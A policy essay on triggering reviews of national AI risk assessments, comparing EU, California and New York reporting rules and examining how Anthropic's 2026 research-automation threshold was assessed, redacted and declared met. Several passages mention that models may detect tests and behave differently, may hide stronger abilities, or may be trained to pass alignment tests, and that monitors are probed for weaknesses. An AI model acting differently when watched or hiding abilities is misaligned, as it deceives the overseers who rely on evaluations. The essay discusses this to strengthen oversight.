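| What happens after the last review | Date only | Trigger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test result crosses the threshold in month 4 | Reviewed in month 18 | Reviewed by month 6 | Reviewed by month 6 |
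| The risk doubles gradually without crossing the threshold | Reviewed in month 18 | Not reviewed | Reviewed in month 18 |
| A new type of attack appears that no indicator covers | Reviewed in month 18 | Not reviewed | Reviewed in month 18 |

The mix is never slower than either method alone, and AI law in Europe and the United States already uses it.

### What AI developers already have to report

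The EU's AI Act places safety duties on companies with the most capable general-purpose models. A company can meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers catastrophic and other large-scale risks. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

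A company that signs the Code gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report for each model, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The company must update the report if it has good reason to think this explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include new abilities from further training or better tools, a serious incident or near miss, and developments that cast doubt on earlier tests. If the company is changing the model, it must update the report before releasing the change. Otherwise, it gets a "reasonable" amount of time, which is a weak deadline.

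Companies must also update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin points out that companies must repeat the full risk assessment before updating a Model Report, and run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Large developers must review their safety frameworks every year and publish any changes within 30 days, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. According to Brookings, they must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within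 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses internally, which may be well ahead of anything on sale. Large developers must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default is every three months, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it communicates that schedule in writing (Mayer Brown, 2025).

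Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and after amendments its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Large developers will then have 72 hours to report a safety incident after establishing that one occurred.

| Rules | Updates by date | Updates by event | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Model Report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | When the case for acceptable risk weakens; before a material change to a model | European AI Office |
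| California, SB 53 | Framework every year; internal-use summary every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | New frontier model; critical incident within 15 days or 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services; frameworks and transparency reports are public |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Framework every year | Safety incident within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

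None of these duties automatically changes a government-wide risk assessment. The European Commission receives both the Model Reports and every member state's summary of its national risk assessment, but the Code does not require the AI Office to combine them. California comes closest, because its reports go to the agency that plans for earthquakes and wildfires. That agency is allowed but not required to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. From January 2027 it must also produce a yearly report of anonymized, combined information about the incidents. This report could help an assessor see a trend, but it would be a slow way to learn about a single alarming incident.

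### An August report overtaken by November

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and events in 2026 tested it. The company published Risk Reports in February and August, and the evaluator METR reviewed parts of both.

The February report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published on 8 May, agreed with this conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". By the time of the review, Anthropic also had Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that, according to a footnote in the review, neither document covered.

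The August report was published on the 14th and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then Anthropic had revised its threshold for research automation. One way to meet it is for capabilities to advance as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

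In the published report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version that METR read was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version.

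In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not. The public wording was therefore defensible, but "not yet by a factor of 2" describes a factor of 1.2 as well as 1.97, and a planner would respond very differently to the two.

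Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it changed the relevant paragraph of its prospectus twice in about two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR published |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's Risk Report, covering the period to 15 July |
| 26 October | Prospectus: Anthropic might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment: this had already happened once, and the company "may imminently meet" its threshold |
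| 5 November | METR's review and its wider assessment of Anthropic's research |
| 9 November | Documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2: that model had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment: the threshold was met |

The August statement was out of date 88 days after publication, and 118 days after the end of the period it covered. On a fixed six-month schedule alone, Anthropic might not have updated it until February 2027, about three months later than it did with the trigger. A national register that repeated the August wording and then waited 18 months for a new edition would have been wrong for most of that time.

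### Observed and expected progress

Anthropic based its 10 November declaration on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy permits this because the threshold requires Anthropic only to "observe or expect" a doubling. The company could therefore say one day that its newest model did not meet the threshold and the next day that the threshold was met.

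A trigger that waits for observed progress will usually be late. Suppose a test index rises by one point a month, the pace then changes, and the tests are noisy enough that nobody trusts a departure from the old trend of less than a certain margin. The delay before anyone can declare a change is

delay = margin / (new pace − old pace)

If the margin is six points, a doubling of the pace to two points a month takes six months to confirm, and a tripling takes three. The faster research continues during those months, and the models it produces may already be in use for the next round of research.

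More data doesn't always settle whether a threshold has been crossed. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's test scores, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. If the error is about equally likely in either direction in proportional terms, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is a bit less than 40%. A company that requires a probability above 50% would not declare the threshold crossed, but one that requires only 25% would. METR's overall judgement also drew on other evidence, and the 95% range doesn't include uncertainty about the method. Whoever sets a threshold should also specify how sure the body in charge must be, because otherwise that body will decide after seeing which answer is more convenient.

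Another option is to trigger a review when AI researchers' work speeds up threefold, which should happen before overall AI progress has doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from such a doubling. Part of overall progress comes from growth in computing power, which had not sped up, so software would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so their labour would have to speed up even more. In a simple model where experiments and labour matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or about four to nine times.

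It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. In informal polls conducted through emoji reactions, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and Brinsa points out that a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run. Trials that randomly assign people to an older or newer model, like METR's small pilot, would be a much better indicator.

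Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already, based on METR's findings about the past year. Four days later Anthropic declared the threshold met, relying partly on what it expected from future models. Anyone with the data can recalculate an observed trend, but a forecast can only be checked later, and only if it was specific. According to Zinner, the filing did not specify which models these were, how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them, or when.

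A forecast should still be able to trigger a review, because waiting would leave no time to prepare. But the declaration that triggers the review should include a testable prediction, such as that a named index will double by a certain month.

### What outsiders could see

Zinner notes that the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts for future models. This makes a declaration based partly on forecasts especially hard to assess.

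Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In remarks that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious argument against publishing the evidence, because an account of how one company doubled its pace could help its competitors do the same. It does not apply in the same way to sharing the evidence with a government official who has a security clearance.

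The terms of outside review have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report under terms that let Anthropic veto publication entirely, although Anthropic made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted material.

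The declaration was easy to miss. It appeared in a document for investors, which a company with no plans to sell shares would not have had to write. Two days later, Zinner checked Anthropic's newsroom and policy page and found no separate announcement. An official who followed only Anthropic's safety publications would still have been relying on the August report.

### Getting the signals to the people who score risks

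Several groups have proposed ways to bring such information to governments sooner. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) asks companies to tell their home governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI's new research abilities. This would start the process when an ability appears rather than after an accident. Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, but agreed that the possibility of a major strategic surprise justified preparing now, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*.

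Evaluators could alert governments instead. In a progress report, METR (2025) planned for its work on capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring to feed directly into "government risk tracking". It already works with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, intended to close the gap between what the company and its evaluators understand. If that team could alert a government on the day it reached a worrying conclusion, officials would not have to wait for a published report. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and an official who heard from them halfway through could have reopened an entry in September.

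In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that much more of the evidence should be public because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control, which leaves an auditor little to verify. Evaluators who see the evidence in private have to rely on judgement that other researchers can't examine or improve. Openness would probably help more than a formal audit when experts understand a risk this poorly. But it would also reveal more to competitors, so governments may have to accept private evidence at first.

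A legislature can also demand the information. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR assessment and whatever else the company's leaders know. A subpoena is useful as a one-time request when someone already suspects there is something to find, but it is too slow and confrontational for routine updates.

The most detailed plan for standing panels and regular briefings is still the one from the UN's advisory body on AI. It includes digests every three months and extra reports on new risks, though the panel that member states created has to report only once a year. The Royal Academy of Engineering had already urged the UK to schedule its review of each risk according to how sensitive that risk is to technological change.

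Quarterly briefings would be fairly easy to arrange, because large developers in California already write internal-use summaries roughly every three months. A national government could ask for the same document. Officials would then wait at most a quarter for new information, and triggers would cover anything urgent between briefings.

In the UK, a modest version would let AISI reopen entries in the NSRA and give the lead department 30 days to respond. AISI understands the technology, and the department would keep control of the score. Since the NSRA is classified, a review could also use evidence that companies won't publish. The public register would need to include only the new score, its date and a sentence on the reason.

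### When the tests stop working

A threshold is useless if the test behind it can no longer tell models apart. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had reached their ceiling by August, and that the company was less confident in its judgement that the risk was low. The title of a November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes research abilities as "getting harder to measure". Someone tracking the scores could mistake a flat line at the top of the scale for a pause in progress.

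The best remedy is to make the loss of a test a trigger by itself, so that when most leading models pass, the entry is reviewed and somebody has to choose a new indicator. The EU's Code similarly lists developments that undermine earlier tests among the grounds for updating a Model Report. Some indicators also have no obvious ceiling, such as how long people take to finish a fixed research task with each new model.

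Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that this may be more common than the company believes, and that models might have stronger hidden abilities. Cotra raises a similar doubt about tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, because training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests.

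This weakens reassuring results more than worrying ones. A model that breaks into a test network is clearly able to do it, but a model that behaves well in a test may not behave well elsewhere. A high score should therefore be enough to start a review, but a low score shouldn't be enough to cancel one. Evidence from ordinary use also helps. Anthropic monitors how its models behave in internal work, and METR has tested both Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems by looking for weaknesses.

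### Relying on the companies

Most of the indicators come from the companies being checked. Brinsa notes that METR, despite its unusual access, worked from records and interviews at Anthropic and did not try the unreleased models itself. California lets developers redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

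A company may also not know that something has gone wrong. Anthropic disclosed in August that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not covered a large set of contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, and that it had not noticed during that time. A 15-day reporting deadline does not help until the company discovers the problem, and a gap that caused no known harm might not count as a critical safety incident.

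Governments can reduce this dependence by running their own tests, as AISI does, and by making it illegal to mislead them. SB 53 prohibits developers from lying about catastrophic risks. But governments will still need companies to volunteer some bad news. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic for revealing alarming information it did not have to reveal. If every admission led to a penalty, companies would have a reason to look less hard for problems, so officials should treat prompt disclosure more leniently than concealment.

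### False alarms and moving thresholds

Sensitive triggers will often raise false alarms. Suppose a dangerous jump in capability occurs in one quarter out of ten. An indicator catches 90% of these jumps, but also gives a false alarm in 20% of quiet quarters. In 100 quarters, it would detect 9 of the 10 jumps and raise 18 false alarms, so only one alarm in three would be real.

This would be a terrible basis for shutting down a service, but it is good enough for starting a two-week review. A second indicator can then decide whether to take more expensive steps. If it is equally accurate and its errors are independent, it will confirm about 8 of the 9 real alarms and between 3 and 4 of the false ones, which means that about 70% of confirmed alarms are real. The price is that the two indicators together miss nearly two of the ten jumps. In practice the errors will overlap, especially if both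 indicators come from the same company, so the improvement would be smaller. (These figures are invented.)

Finally, whoever sets a threshold may change it as AI systems approach it. Anthropic's August report has a section on its updated threshold for automating AI research, and the revised policy took effect in July, four months before the company declared the threshold met. This does not prove bad faith, and the company did make the declaration. But a company that sets the threshold, measures progress towards it, decides whether it has been crossed and chooses the response could avoid an unwelcome result at any of those steps.

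A threshold tied to a saturated test has to change, so revisions should not be banned. It would be better to publish each revision with the reason for it, and to report against both the old and new versions for at least a year. A government that uses company thresholds in its own risk assessment should also keep its own written version of them. Then, if Anthropic or another developer later raises its threshold, the official responsible for the risk would still have to carry out the review.
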